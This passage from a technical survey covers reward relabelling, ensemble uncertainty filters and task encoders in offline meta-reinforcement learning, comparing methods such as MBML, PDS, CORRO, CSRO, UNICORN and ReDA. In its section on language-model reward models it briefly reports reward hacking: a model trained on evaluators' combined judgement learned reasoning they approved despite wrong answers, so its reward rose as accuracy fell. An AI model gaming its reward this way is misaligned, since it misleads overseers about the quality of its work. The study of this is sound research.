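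Relabelling needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some reward models output a variance with each prediction, but according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for the reward models used with language models, this variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. Such a model would learn from E's data that eastward rewards don't vary, and it would learn nothing about northward ones. The networks in an ensemble trained on squared error all learn to predict the average reward, so with enough data their predictions agree even when the rewards are noisy. Their predictions can still differ for movements missing from the data.

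### Why separately trained networks disagree away from their data

Each network starts from random weights, and training changes only what affects the error on the stored data. Suppose E's reward model is linear and predicts a·vₓ + w·vᵧ. Its squared error on an eastward transition is (ac − c)². Training moves a to 1 but leaves w at its random starting value, because w doesn't affect this error. Two models trained this way give the same prediction for going east and different predictions for going north.

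Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, derive a similar result for very wide neural networks. Their ensembles estimate returns, but setting the discount factor to zero turns the estimate into one of the immediate reward. Let f₀ be a network's random function before training, X the training inputs and R their rewards. After training, the prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = C·R + [f₀(x) − C·f₀(X)],

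where C is a row of weights that depends on how similar x is to each training input. The first term is the same for every member of the ensemble. The bracket is the part of the random starting function that training did not cancel. It is zero at a training input, and it can be large when x resembles none of them. The standard deviation of the bracket across members is their disagreement.

The rewards R don't appear in the bracket, so in this idealized case the disagreement depends on the network's design and on where the data lie. Neither the stored rewards nor the accuracy of the prediction for x affects it. Networks of ordinary size follow the formula only approximately, but it suggests that disagreement is closer to a measure of distance from the data than of error.

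Ghasemipour and colleagues also show that ensemble members need to be independent. Offline algorithms often train an ensemble of value functions towards one shared, deliberately low target. This is meant to make the final estimate cautious, but it raised the estimate in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems. Ensembles that save compute by approximating separate networks also performed worse than fully separate networks on the harder tasks. MBML avoids both problems because each of its reward models is a separate network that learns directly from the stored rewards.

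### MBML's filter

Each task has 20 small reward networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They start from different random weights and draw their own samples from the task's dataset. To relabel a transition from task j for task i, MBML does the following:

1. It computes all 20 predictions of task i's reward for the stored state and action.
2. It calculates their standard deviation.
3. If the standard deviation is below a threshold, it keeps the transition and uses the mean prediction as the new reward.
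4. Otherwise it leaves the transition out of the relabelled set.

When tasks differ in their physics, an ensemble of 20 larger networks predicts the next state in the same way, with a threshold of 0.1.

The reward threshold depends on the task family because reward scales differ. The last column of the table shows the average return of the agents that generated the data, divided by episode length, as a rough indication of scale.

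| Task family | Threshold | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| AntDir | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| AntGoal | 0.1 | −0.50 |
| HumanoidDir-M | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| UmazeGoal-M | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| WalkerParam | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| HalfCheetahVel | 0.05 | −0.12 |

As with the reward models' errors, it is more useful to compare the threshold with the difference between two tasks' rewards for the same movement than with the average reward. The threshold is about 2% of the average reward in AntDir, HumanoidDir-M and UmazeGoal-M, which looks strict. Li and colleagues say they did not search extensively for their settings. They don't report how many transitions the filter removed, so it is hard to know whether it removed most of the relabelled data or almost none.

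### Five reward models for task E

Suppose E has five reward models of the form vₓ + w·vᵧ, with w equal to 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3. All five fit E's data perfectly. For N's velocity (0, c), they predict rewards of 0.5c, −0.3c, 0.1c, −0.6c and 0.3c. The mean is 0 and the average squared deviation is 0.16c², so the standard deviation is 0.4c.

With a threshold of 0.1, a northward transition passes the filter only if its speed is below 0.25. If N's agent started from rest, its dataset would include some movement that slow, and the filter would keep only that part. For northward movement at speed v, E's true reward is 0 and N's is v, so the two rewards differ by less than 0.25 at speeds below 0.25 and by 1 at speed 1. The filter therefore keeps the transitions on which the two tasks are hardest to tell apart.

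The same thing happens with tasks that are closer together. For movement 10° north of east, the five models' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.07 times the speed, so transitions pass at speeds up to about 1.4. But E's reward for that movement is only 1.5% lower than the reward from a task with that target direction. An encoder would have to detect this difference, which errors in the predicted labels could easily hide.

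In the East/North case, the mean prediction of 0 is correct, so the filter discards good labels. The mean is correct partly by luck, because the starting weights average 0 and E gives no reward for going north. If E's true reward were vₓ + vᵧ, its stored data, the five models and their standard deviation would all be the same, but the mean would be wrong by c. Nothing in E's data distinguishes these cases, so dropping the transitions is reasonable.

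The filter keeps wrong labels from misleading the encoder, but it can't supply correct ones. If it drops every northward transition, the relabelled set C_N→E is empty and the triplet loss has nothing to compare. With only these two tasks, the encoder would go back to learning from the original data, where it can ignore rewards.

### Errors that every model shares

If all five models learn that reward is speed, they all predict c for going north. The standard deviation of their predictions is then 0, so every northward transition passes the filter with the wrong label. Networks with the same inputs, design and training data may well make the same mistake.

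The earlier target-speed example is more realistic. In that example, a straight line fits the data but is wrong beyond the target. MBML's reward networks use rectified linear units, which make each network's output piecewise linear. Outside the data, all 20 networks could continue roughly the same line and so predict similar wrong rewards.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't detect. They study models that score a language model's answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Suppose the error of model j is g + uⱼ, where g is the same for all the models and the uⱼ are independent of g and of each other, with the same variance. All the errors average zero. For 20 models,

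variance of the mean prediction's error = Var(g) + Var(u)/20

expected squared disagreement = (19/20)·Var(u).

The second line does not include the shared error g. If each model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and there is no shared error, the models typically disagree by about 0.39. A threshold of 0.1 would then usually reject their mean, even though the mean is typically off by only 0.09. If the models' own errors instead have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the shared error has a standard deviation of 1, the models disagree by about 0.05, and their mean would usually pass even though it is typically off by about 1.

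Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that the models don't share. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, 20 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce the error of the mean about as much as two independent models would.

They also prove that no calculation on the predictions alone can reveal the shared error. Adding any amount to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, five predictions of c fit equally well with a task in which going north earns c and all the models are right, and with task E, where all the models are wrong by c. Distinguishing the two requires outside information, such as a real reward for going north, or a further assumption about the rewards.

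Disagreement between the models can therefore reveal a prediction that the data don't determine, as long as the models extrapolate differently. It doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

### The evidence from MBML

There is little direct evidence that the ensemble helped MBML. The reward error on another task's data was low both with the ensemble and with a single model. If a single model is already accurate there, the filter has few errors to catch.

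Li and colleagues tested the ensemble's effect on returns only on HumanoidDir-M, and only after further online training. They trained one version of MBML with 20 reward models per task and another with a single model, initialized an agent from each, and let the agents keep learning on new tasks. Without the ensemble, returns varied more and levelled off at a lower value.

This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a single model has no standard deviation, so removing the ensemble removes both the filter and the averaging of predictions. These can have very different effects. In the five-model example, averaging produced the correct label and the filter discarded it. Second, the agents collected new data with real rewards before the final measurement. A more direct test would have compared 20 models with and without the filter, and measured returns on new tasks before any further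 training.

The fourth NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper raised this problem. The reviewer inferred from the use of an ensemble that the reward models also suffered from the lack of overlap, and asked why Li and colleagues had not tested the ensemble in the purely offline setting. They added a comparison in their reply, but the reviewer pointed out that it measured only the accuracy of the rewards, not the final agent's performance.

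### Recent tests with language models

Most recent work on reward-model ensembles concerns language models. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It then scores answers to prompts, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement much as MBML does. It treats a high standard deviation across reward models trained with different data or random seeds as a sign that an answer is unlike the training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) concludes that disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what the models have learned. But its ensemble consists of several small output layers on top of one shared network, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. An error in the shared network can affect every member without making them disagree.

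A better test of a filter is how often a model is both confident and wrong, which *RewardUQ* measures. A model counts as confident if its ranges of plausible scores for two answers don't overlap, and as wrong if it ranks the answers in the wrong order. Across the methods compared, the network's size and starting weights mattered most. Networks already tuned for scoring answers were a better starting point than the general-purpose ones used in most earlier work. This suggests that the quality of an uncertainty estimate depends heavily on what the ensemble members have in common before training.

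Other findings are less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Using that uncertainty to choose new training examples did no better than choosing at random. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first became more accurate on school mathematics problems. With more training, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved despite the wrong answers, so combining their judgements did not remove this shared error.

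*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that an ensemble's variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, and that it can fail to do so partly because of the training data. The usual method records only which answer is better, so a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%. MBML's reward models learn from numerical rewards, so they don't have this particular problem.

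The results also carry over imperfectly because a language model searches for answers with high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyze a system that generates K answers and picks the one with the highest mean score. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most √(2v ln K), where v is a bound on the variance of the mean's error. This limit rises from zero at K = 1 to about three standard deviations at K = 100, since the search tends to pick answers that the ensemble overrates. Training MBML's encoder involves no such search, but training a policy on predicted rewards does.

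### Training a policy on uncertain rewards

Yu and colleagues give a formula for the loss that wrong rewards cause in policy training, which shows why overestimates are particularly harmful:

reward bias = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ (d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) · (r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)).

Here d_data and d_π are the frequencies with which the data and the learned policy visit a state-action pair, r is the true reward, and r̂ is the assigned reward. When the policy visits an overestimated pair more often than the data do, both brackets are negative, so their product is positive and the loss grows. If r̂ is never above r, the second bracket can't be negative, so pairs that the policy visits more often can't increase the loss.

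This is the reasoning behind UDS (unlabelled data sharing), which doesn't train a reward model. It gives every transition without a reward the lowest reward possible in the task. In the medium maze with a single goal, where predicted rewards had failed completely, UDS scored 82.7, almost as high as with true rewards. It also worked when many of its labels were wrong. In one check on data shared between tasks, about 60% of the relabelled data was successful at the new task, but UDS labelled all of it as failure.

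Yu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Extra data reduces the error from having few samples, which in their bound grows with the square of the task's effective length, 1/(1 − γ). The loss from wrong rewards grows only linearly with that length. In long tasks with little labelled data, the benefit of the extra transitions can therefore outweigh the harm from wrong labels.

UDS can also hurt performance. On a hopping-robot task with 10,000 labelled transitions of medium quality, adding a million random transitions labelled with the minimum reward lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9. Yu and colleagues suggest that the random data added neither good behaviour nor much useful coverage. Keeping only the extra transitions with high values under the agent's own conservative value estimate raised the score to 33.2.

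### Subtracting the uncertainty

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method between UDS and plain reward prediction. Provable Data Sharing (PDS) uses an ensemble of 10 reward models, but it doesn't discard the transitions on which they disagree. It lowers their reward instead:

r̂(s, a) = max(μ(s, a) − k·σ(s, a), 0),

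where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and k sets the size of the penalty. Rewards in this formula are never negative. With k = 0, PDS is ordinary reward prediction. As k grows, any prediction with some disagreement falls to 0, which gives the same label as UDS.

In the East/North example, suppose the agent can't exceed speed c, so E's rewards lie between −c and c. Adding c to all of them makes the lowest reward 0. Going east then earns 2c, and going north should earn c. The five models predict c on average for going north, with a standard deviation of 0.4c. The label for going north is 0.6c with k = 1, and 0 with k = 2.5 or more. Either way, the policy correctly prefers east.

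In the experiments, Hu and colleagues replace the mean with the lowest of the 10 predictions. They set k automatically to 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from the labelled data to the unlabelled data, so a 10% drop gives a k of 2.5. If the average is the same or higher on the unlabelled data, k is 0.

Like MBML's filter, PDS can't detect an error that all the models share. If they all learn that reward is speed, they predict 2c for going north, the same as for going east. Their standard deviation is 0, so PDS subtracts nothing from the predicted reward, and the policy isn't trained to prefer east.

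The theoretical guarantee covers a simpler case, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most

1/((1 − γ)²·√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + 1/((1 − γ)·√(N₀C₀)),

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each dataset covers the behaviour of the best policy. Unlabelled data can shrink the first term, because it shows how the environment behaves. It can't shrink the second, because it contains no information about rewards. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the linear assumption rarely holds in practice. They extend the approach to a more flexible class of functions, but their version requires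 data that cover every policy under consideration.

The two research groups got quite different results on similar tasks. In the table, higher scores are better. The groups use different scales for the robot-arm tasks, so those scores are comparable only within a row. "Labelled" refers to the data that came with rewards, and a dash means the group didn't report a result for that method in the comparison.

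| Data | Study | Minimum reward (UDS) | Predicted reward | PDS | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Yu and colleagues | 56.4 | 41.0 | – | 59.4 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | Hu and colleagues | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |
| Hopping robot, expert labelled, random added | Yu and colleagues | 78.6 | 67.6 | – | 86.1 |
| Hopping robot, expert labelled, random added | Hu and colleagues | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
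| Hopping robot, random labelled, expert added | Yu and colleagues | 95.9 | – | – | 102.8 |
| Hopping robot, random labelled, expert added | Hu and colleagues | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |

Yu and colleagues found that minimum rewards worked better than predicted ones on the robot-arm tasks, and Hu and colleagues found the reverse. When expert data was added to random data, UDS nearly matched true rewards in one study and almost completely failed in the other. The studies used different offline algorithms and, for the hopping robot, different amounts of data, and either difference could have affected the results. For that robot, Yu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled and a million unlabelled transitions, while Hu and colleagues used 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled.

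PDS did better than plain prediction in all three of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, which supports the idea that overestimated rewards are harmful. But PDS also did better than training on the true rewards in all three, so its advantage can't come only from more accurate labels. Caution in estimating rewards can improve the policy but may make the labels less accurate.

### Why caution doesn't help the encoder

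Underestimating a reward is usually safer for a policy than overestimating it. A policy for task E can do well even if it badly underestimates the reward for going north, because it never needs to go there. The encoder, however, needs that reward to recognize E from northward movement, so an error in either direction can cause it to identify the wrong task.

In the example, UDS's labels could mislead an encoder, though they would not harm a policy. In the original units, E's lowest possible reward is −c, so UDS would give that label to all of N's transitions. An encoder trained on these labels would learn that going north earns −c in E and c in N. When an agent in E goes north, it actually receives 0, which is halfway between the two, so the encoder could infer either task.

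MBML's filter suits the encoder better than a penalty would, because it doesn't deliberately push the labels in one direction.

### Choosing which rewards to label

If someone can supply a few real rewards, an ensemble can help decide which ones to request. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this for a single task with a fixed dataset that initially has no rewards. Their method, SURE, repeatedly requests a reward, retrains a cautious reward model of the kind used in PDS, and trains a new policy on the resulting labels.

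To choose which transition to query, SURE multiplies a measure of uncertainty by an estimate of how likely the transition is to lead to states that currently look valuable. Uncertainty alone could select a transition that a good policy would never reach, and knowing its reward wouldn't improve the policy. The table shows the percentage of states in each dataset that needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return it would have had with every reward. Lower is better, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

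| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random. It helped much more on the half-cheetah, where Zhang and colleagues think uncertainty about the rewards was the main obstacle. They conclude that neither uncertainty nor the estimate of what leads to valuable states is reliable by itself.

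A task encoder would need a different rule, since SURE is designed to find rewards that help a policy on its own task. In the East/North example, the most useful query is the reward for going north in E. The answer, 0, would rule out "reward is speed" and set w to 0 in all five linear models. A rule that queries the transition with the most disagreement would choose this one if the models had different values of w, but it would have no basis for choosing it if they had all learned that reward is speed, because they would then agree.

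Zhang and colleagues' theory calculates uncertainty from the features of the labelled transitions, so a movement can count as unfamiliar even when every model agrees about it. With vₓ and vᵧ as the features, c = 1 and 100 labelled eastward transitions, the uncertainty is about 0.1 for going east and 1 for going north. This works only if the features distinguish the two directions. If speed were the only feature, both movements would have an uncertainty of about 0.1.

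## Alternatives to one reward model per task

MBML needs the reward for going north in task E, but can only estimate it with a model trained on E's eastward data. Other methods pool the data from all tasks, replace the missing reward with random noise, or change the encoder's training loss so that it doesn't require that reward. But unless the agent collects new data, every method must assume something about going north in E.

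### Contrasts between transitions with the same state and action

CORRO, the method of Yuan and Lu, trains the encoder to match two transitions from the same task against negative examples, which ideally share the first transition's state and action. The loss for one matching pair is

−log [ exp(S(z, z′)) / (exp(S(z, z′)) + Σₖ exp(S(z, zₖ))) ],

where z and z′ are the encodings of the matching transitions and the zₖ are the encodings of the negative examples. S is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite vectors. An encoder that ignores rewards and next states gives every negative example the same encoding as the first transition, so each S(z, zₖ) is 1, the worst possible value. MBML's triplet loss penalizes the same fault by comparing whole context sets.

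After this training, a second network combines the encodings of a context set into a weighted average. It learns the weights together with the policy and value function, so it can give more weight to transitions that reveal the task.

The table shows CORRO's average returns when the context comes from a policy trained on the test task, policies trained on other tasks, or a random policy.

| Task family | Negative examples | Test task's policy | Other tasks' policies | Random policy |
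|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | noisy rewards | −5.19 | −6.39 | −5.59 |
| Ant-Dir | noisy rewards | 156.8 | 154.7 | 163.0 |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | generative model | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Walker-Param | generative model | 301.5 | 284.0 | 300.5 |
| Hopper-Param | real transitions from other tasks | 267.6 | 268.0 | 273.3 |

With contexts from other tasks' policies, CORRO did better than Offline PEARL and FOCAL in all five families. The gap was largest on Half-Cheetah-Vel, where the other two had collapsed, but CORRO still lost 56 points there.

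Much of the improvement on Half-Cheetah-Vel seems to come from applying the loss to single transitions. When Yuan and Lu gave FOCAL the same kind of loss but kept its use of whole trajectories, it scored −208.2, no better than before. Using generated negative examples instead of real transitions from other tasks added only about 8 points.

This may be because a set of 64 transitions almost always includes one that identifies the dataset, even when two datasets are 90% shared, as in the earlier example. A single transition usually doesn't identify the dataset, so the encoder has to use its reward.

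### One generative model, or random noise

Yuan and Lu generate negative examples with a conditional variational autoencoder trained on the pooled data from all tasks. This network takes a state, an action and a random vector, and outputs a reward and a next state. The random vector accounts for whatever the state and action don't determine, including the task. If the stored data contained northward movement with a reward of 0 in E and c in N, some random vectors would produce a reward of 0 and others a reward of c.

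Unlike MBML, this method doesn't need every task's model to be accurate for every state-action pair. Yuan and Lu observe that a pair usually appears in several datasets, if not in all of them. The pooled model therefore works if the rewards from the tasks whose datasets contain a pair are representative of the rewards possible there.

In the East/North data, only N's data includes the velocity (0, c), and the reward there is always c. Since the reward doesn't vary, the random vector isn't needed to predict it, and the training loss discourages the network from encoding information in the vector. The model then outputs c for this velocity regardless of the random vector, which explains its collapse on Point-Robot.

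When tasks differ only in their rewards, CORRO can instead add random noise to the stored reward. A northward transition from N then has negative examples with the same velocity but rewards such as 0.4c or 1.7c. An encoder that relies on velocity alone can't distinguish these examples from the original transition, even though the two datasets don't overlap.

Noise only teaches the encoder that northward movement with a reward other than c doesn't belong with N's data. It doesn't estimate E's reward for going north. When an agent in E goes north and receives 0, the encoder should no longer infer N, but nothing in its training links that transition to E, so the policy may receive a z unlike any it was trained on. Yuan and Lu accept that noise doesn't reproduce the true distribution of rewards, but argue that its variety makes the encoder more robust.

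### Removing information about behaviour

*Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (CSRO; Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps FOCAL's loss, which groups context sets by task, and adds a penalty on the information that the task representation z shares with states and actions. CSRO does not generate rewards.

To measure that information, they train a second network q to predict a transition's encoding from its state and action alone. The penalty is

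L_CLUB = Eᵢ[ log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − Eⱼ log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ].

The first term is high if the state and action predict the transition's own encoding well. The second measures how well they predict the encodings of other transitions, on average. If the state and action don't help predict z, the two terms cancel. The network q learns to predict the encodings better while the encoder learns to make them harder to predict. The encoder's full loss is L_FOCAL + λL_CLUB, where λ weights the penalty.

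CSRO also changes how the agent explores a new task. A PEARL-style agent first samples a random z and acts on it, so its first context resembles the behaviour for some training task, whichever task it faces. CSRO's agent instead starts with random actions and then updates z at every step.

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues gave this random start only to CSRO, but they also ran a fairer one in which every method used it. The table shows average returns on unseen tasks, with the usual exploration before the arrow and the random start after it.

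| Method | Point-Robot | Half-Cheetah-Vel | Walker with varying physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | −9.2 → −6.4 | −68.5 → −48.4 | 319.7 → 344.2 |
| CORRO | −10.5 → −7.8 | −92.1 → −65.6 | 275.2 → 312.5 |
| FOCAL | −14.9 → −11.8 | −69.5 → −60.9 | 247.5 → 253.3 |
| Offline PEARL | −17.8 → −17.0 | −162.8 → −133.7 | 262.0 → 284.5 |
| BOReL without true rewards | −23.2 → −21.6 | −56.1 → −90.1 | 245.8 → 260.6 |

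CSRO's loss is FOCAL's plus the penalty, so the difference between their scores indicates what the penalty adds. The penalty added more than 5 points on Point-Robot with either kind of exploration. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, it made almost no difference with the usual exploration, where BOReL did best, but CSRO scored 12.5 points higher than FOCAL with the random start.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues pursue the same goal by trying to reduce the information z shares with the behaviour policy itself. Since that policy is unknown, they train a generator to imitate the behaviour in the data and use its samples to estimate this shared information.

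A penalty of this kind assumes that z can identify the task from the rewards instead of from behaviour. That is possible only if the datasets overlap. In the East/North data, velocity determines the reward, so any z that distinguishes the tasks is predictable from velocity. The penalty therefore counteracts FOCAL's loss, which pushes E and N apart.

### Upper and lower bounds on task information

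Li, Zhang and colleagues bring these methods into one framework, which they call UNICORN, using their bounds on I(Z; M). FOCAL maximizes the upper bound, I(Z; X). They prove that CORRO maximizes the lower one, I(Z; X_t | X_b), up to constants that the encoder can't change. (X_b is the states and actions, and X_t the rewards and next states.)

CSRO falls in between. The penalty L_CLUB is at least I(Z; X_b), and the chain rule gives I(Z; X_b) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X_t | X_b). Leaving out constants,

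L_CSRO ≥ −I(Z; X) + λI(Z; X_b) = −[(1 − λ)I(Z; X) + λI(Z; X_t | X_b)].

Lowering CSRO's loss therefore raises a lower bound on a mixture of FOCAL's and CORRO's objectives. The mixture is FOCAL's objective when λ = 0 and CORRO's when λ = 1.

In the East/North data, I(Z; X_t | X_b) is always zero, so the mixture equals 1 − λ bits when the encoder separates the two tasks. If λ is below 1, separating them still increases the mixture, and the encoder can do so using velocity alone. At λ = 1 separating them has no effect on the mixture, and above 1 merging them gives a higher value.

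Li, Zhang and colleagues derive two algorithms from the framework. UNICORN-SUP trains a classifier to name the training task from z. UNICORN-SS adds a reconstruction loss to FOCAL's:

L_recon = −E[ log p(r, s′ | z, s, a) ]  and  L_SS = L_recon + α/(1 − α) · L_FOCAL.

Here p is a decoder network, shared by all tasks, that predicts the reward and next state from the state, the action and z. When tasks give different rewards for the same state and action, the decoder can predict those rewards only if z identifies the task. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

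They trained each method on 20 tasks and tested it on 20 others. The table shows returns averaged over six random seeds, with context from the usual behaviour policies before the arrow and from policies trained on other tasks after it. Reach is a robot-arm task.

| Task family | UNICORN-SS | UNICORN-SUP | CSRO | CORRO | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Dir | 1,307 → 1,296 | 1,296 → 1,130 | 1,180 → 458 | 704 → 245 | 1,186 → 861 |
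| HalfCheetah-Vel | −22 → −94 | −25 → −91 | −28 → −102 | −37 → −112 | −22 → −97 |
| Ant-Dir | 267 → 236 | 250 → 239 | 276 → 233 | 148 → 120 | 217 → 173 |
| Hopper-Param | 316 → 304 | 312 → 302 | 310 → 301 | 283 → 272 | 302 → 297 |
| Walker-Param | 419 → 407 | 322 → 312 | 310 → 279 | 277 → 213 | 308 → 286 |
| Reach | 2,775 → 2,604 | 2,681 → 2,641 | 2,720 → 2,801 | 2,468 → 2,322 | 2,424 → 2,316 |

UNICORN-SS had a clear advantage with out-of-distribution contexts in two task families. On HalfCheetah-Dir, where the tasks are to run forwards or backwards, it lost almost none of its return, while CSRO lost more than half. On Walker-Param, it was well ahead of every other method. In three of the other families, its lead over CSRO was no larger than the variation between seeds, and CSRO did better on Reach.

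With out-of-distribution contexts, CORRO scored lower than FOCAL in five families and about the same on Reach. The theory implies that CORRO should be more robust, because maximizing a lower bound on I(Z; M) is safer than maximizing an upper bound. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the proof assumes negative examples with other tasks' true rewards and next states, while CORRO has to generate them.

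In a further test on Ant-Dir, each dataset came from policies of a single skill level, and CORRO scored close to zero whether they were random, medium or expert. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its generator of negative examples, which would have little overlap to learn from in narrow datasets. Yuan and Lu had used noisy rewards for Ant-Dir, so this explanation applies only if the new test used the generative model. With expert data and out-of-distribution contexts, UNICORN-SS scored 262, FOCAL 246 and CSRO 202. FOCAL's good result is surprising, since expert datasets should overlap least.

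Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't explain how a better z leads to a better policy. *Scrutinize What We Ignore* makes the related criticism that earlier methods rely on the intuition that raising I(Z; M) will improve the policy.

### Shared decoders and missing rewards

UNICORN-SS needs no reward for going north in E, because it trains the decoder only on stored transitions. But in the East/North data, the decoder can predict a reward of c every time without using z. The reconstruction loss then doesn't train the encoder to use rewards, and the encoder can minimize FOCAL's part of the loss by separating the tasks by velocity.

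A shared decoder is more useful when there are many tasks. Suppose the target directions are spread around a circle and each agent strays a little from its target. A decoder could then learn from all the tasks how the reward falls as the movement turns away from the target, and apply that pattern to every z, whereas a separate model for each task has to learn it from that task's data alone. This assumes that the tasks follow a common pattern and that similar tasks have similar z.

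Li, Zhang and colleagues used the decoder to prepare an agent for directions outside the training range. They trained on 20 neighbouring directions in Ant-Dir, added random noise to each z, and had the decoder generate rewards and next states for the resulting imaginary tasks. They also trained the policy on this data. Their method was the only one in the comparison with a positive return on the unseen directions.

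SMAC, the method of Pong and colleagues, uses a shared decoder to label new experience. After offline training, the agent collects more episodes in the environment without receiving rewards. SMAC infers z from a training task's stored data, and the decoder predicts the reward that task would give for each new transition. The agent then continues training on these episodes, so it learns from contexts that its own exploration produced.

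In the East/North example, SMAC's agent could go north while training on task E and observe where it ends up. The reward label would still come from a decoder trained only on rewards of c, so the new episodes would add real states and actions but no evidence about rewards. The decoder predicts only rewards, so the method suits tasks with the same dynamics. Gao and colleagues object that SMAC needs a large amount of online data, and Yuan and Lu exclude such data from their setting.

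GENTLE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains its encoder by reconstruction alone. Let x stand for the state-action pairs in a context set and y for the correct rewards and next states. Zhou and colleagues prove that

I(M; z) ≥ I(M; y | x) + J,

where J is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the correct y. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the encoder. It measures how well the task's responses to those pairs could identify the task, so the choice of pairs matters as much as the loss.

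The proof requires x to have the same distribution in every task. The original East/North data violate this, since E has only eastward movement and N has only northward movement. If each task had equal numbers of eastward and northward movements, the correct rewards would identify the task and I(M; y | x) would be one bit.

GENTLE's relabelled data approximate this condition, because their states come from all the datasets and their actions from the current policy. But the bound assumes correct rewards, and GENTLE gets its rewards from a separate model for each task.

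In one set of comparisons on Ant-Dir, GENTLE's average return on the training tasks was 570, compared with 490 for FOCAL, 70 for BOReL and −2 for CORRO. On unseen tasks, GENTLE scored 502, BOReL 88 and CORRO 21. CORRO did slightly better than GENTLE on Point-Robot's training tasks, scoring −5.8 against −6.5.

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe UNICORN-SS without FOCAL's loss, which leaves only reconstruction, as equivalent to GENTLE. The two have the same kind of objective, but UNICORN trains on stored transitions and GENTLE on relabelled ones. On Ant-Dir with out-of-distribution contexts, the reconstruction-only version of UNICORN had a return of 200, compared with 236 for the full method.

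### Generating the most confusing data

*Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* introduces ReDA, a method for tasks that share a reward function but differ in their dynamics. According to the paper, relabelling can handle tasks that differ only in their rewards, though Yuan and Lu's poor results with learned relabelling suggest that this is too optimistic. When the dynamics differ, changing the next state changes everything that follows, so ReDA simulates whole sequences of steps.

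ReDA first trains several models of each task's dynamics. An adversarial policy then acts inside these models and tries to produce transitions that make the task hard to identify. Its reward at each step is

(increase in the encoder's confusion) − λ₁ · (model uncertainty) + λ₂ · (predicted task reward).

The uncertainty penalty is meant to keep the policy where the models are accurate, and the task reward keeps the policy's behaviour relevant to the task. Training alternates between the encoder, which learns from the simulated data, and the adversary, which searches for new ways to confuse the encoder.

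A simple test used a pendulum under normal and double gravity. The training data came from a policy that scored 100 under normal gravity and one that scored 50 under double gravity. The test context came from a policy that scored 50 under normal gravity, so an encoder that had learned to recognize skill level would infer double gravity. ReDA's encoder placed the context close to the normal-gravity data, while FOCAL's encoder and a version of ReDA's without augmentation did not.

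The main experiments used four simulated robots. Gravity or joint damping was set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times its normal value in training, and tests also included 0.8 and 1.2 times. The training data for each task came from one, three or five saved policies, far fewer than in CORRO's experiments. The table shows the average score over all 21 combinations.

| Source of the context | ReDA | Same agent without augmentation | CORRO | FOCAL |
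|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 3,072.5 | 2,484.2 | 2,315.4 | 2,232.4 |
| Other saved policies | 2,845.3 | 2,189.1 | 1,821.6 | 2,042.4 |

ReDA had the highest score in all 21 combinations when the agent collected its own context and in 20 of 21 with the other policies. The adversary's contribution to this is less clear. For a walking robot with varying gravity and data from one policy, the score was 834 without simulated data, 1,198 with simulated data from random behaviour, and 1,350 with the adversary. With data from five policies, simulated data from random behaviour didn't help, but the adversary raised the score from 1,349 to 2,421.

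ReDA starts its simulations from states in every task's dataset, so each dynamics model has to make predictions for states that its own task's agent may never have visited. The uncertainty penalty uses the largest standard deviation that any of a task's models predicts for the next state, which the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty. This penalty may miss errors in unfamiliar states, because a model can predict a small standard deviation where it has no data.

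### Encoders from 2026

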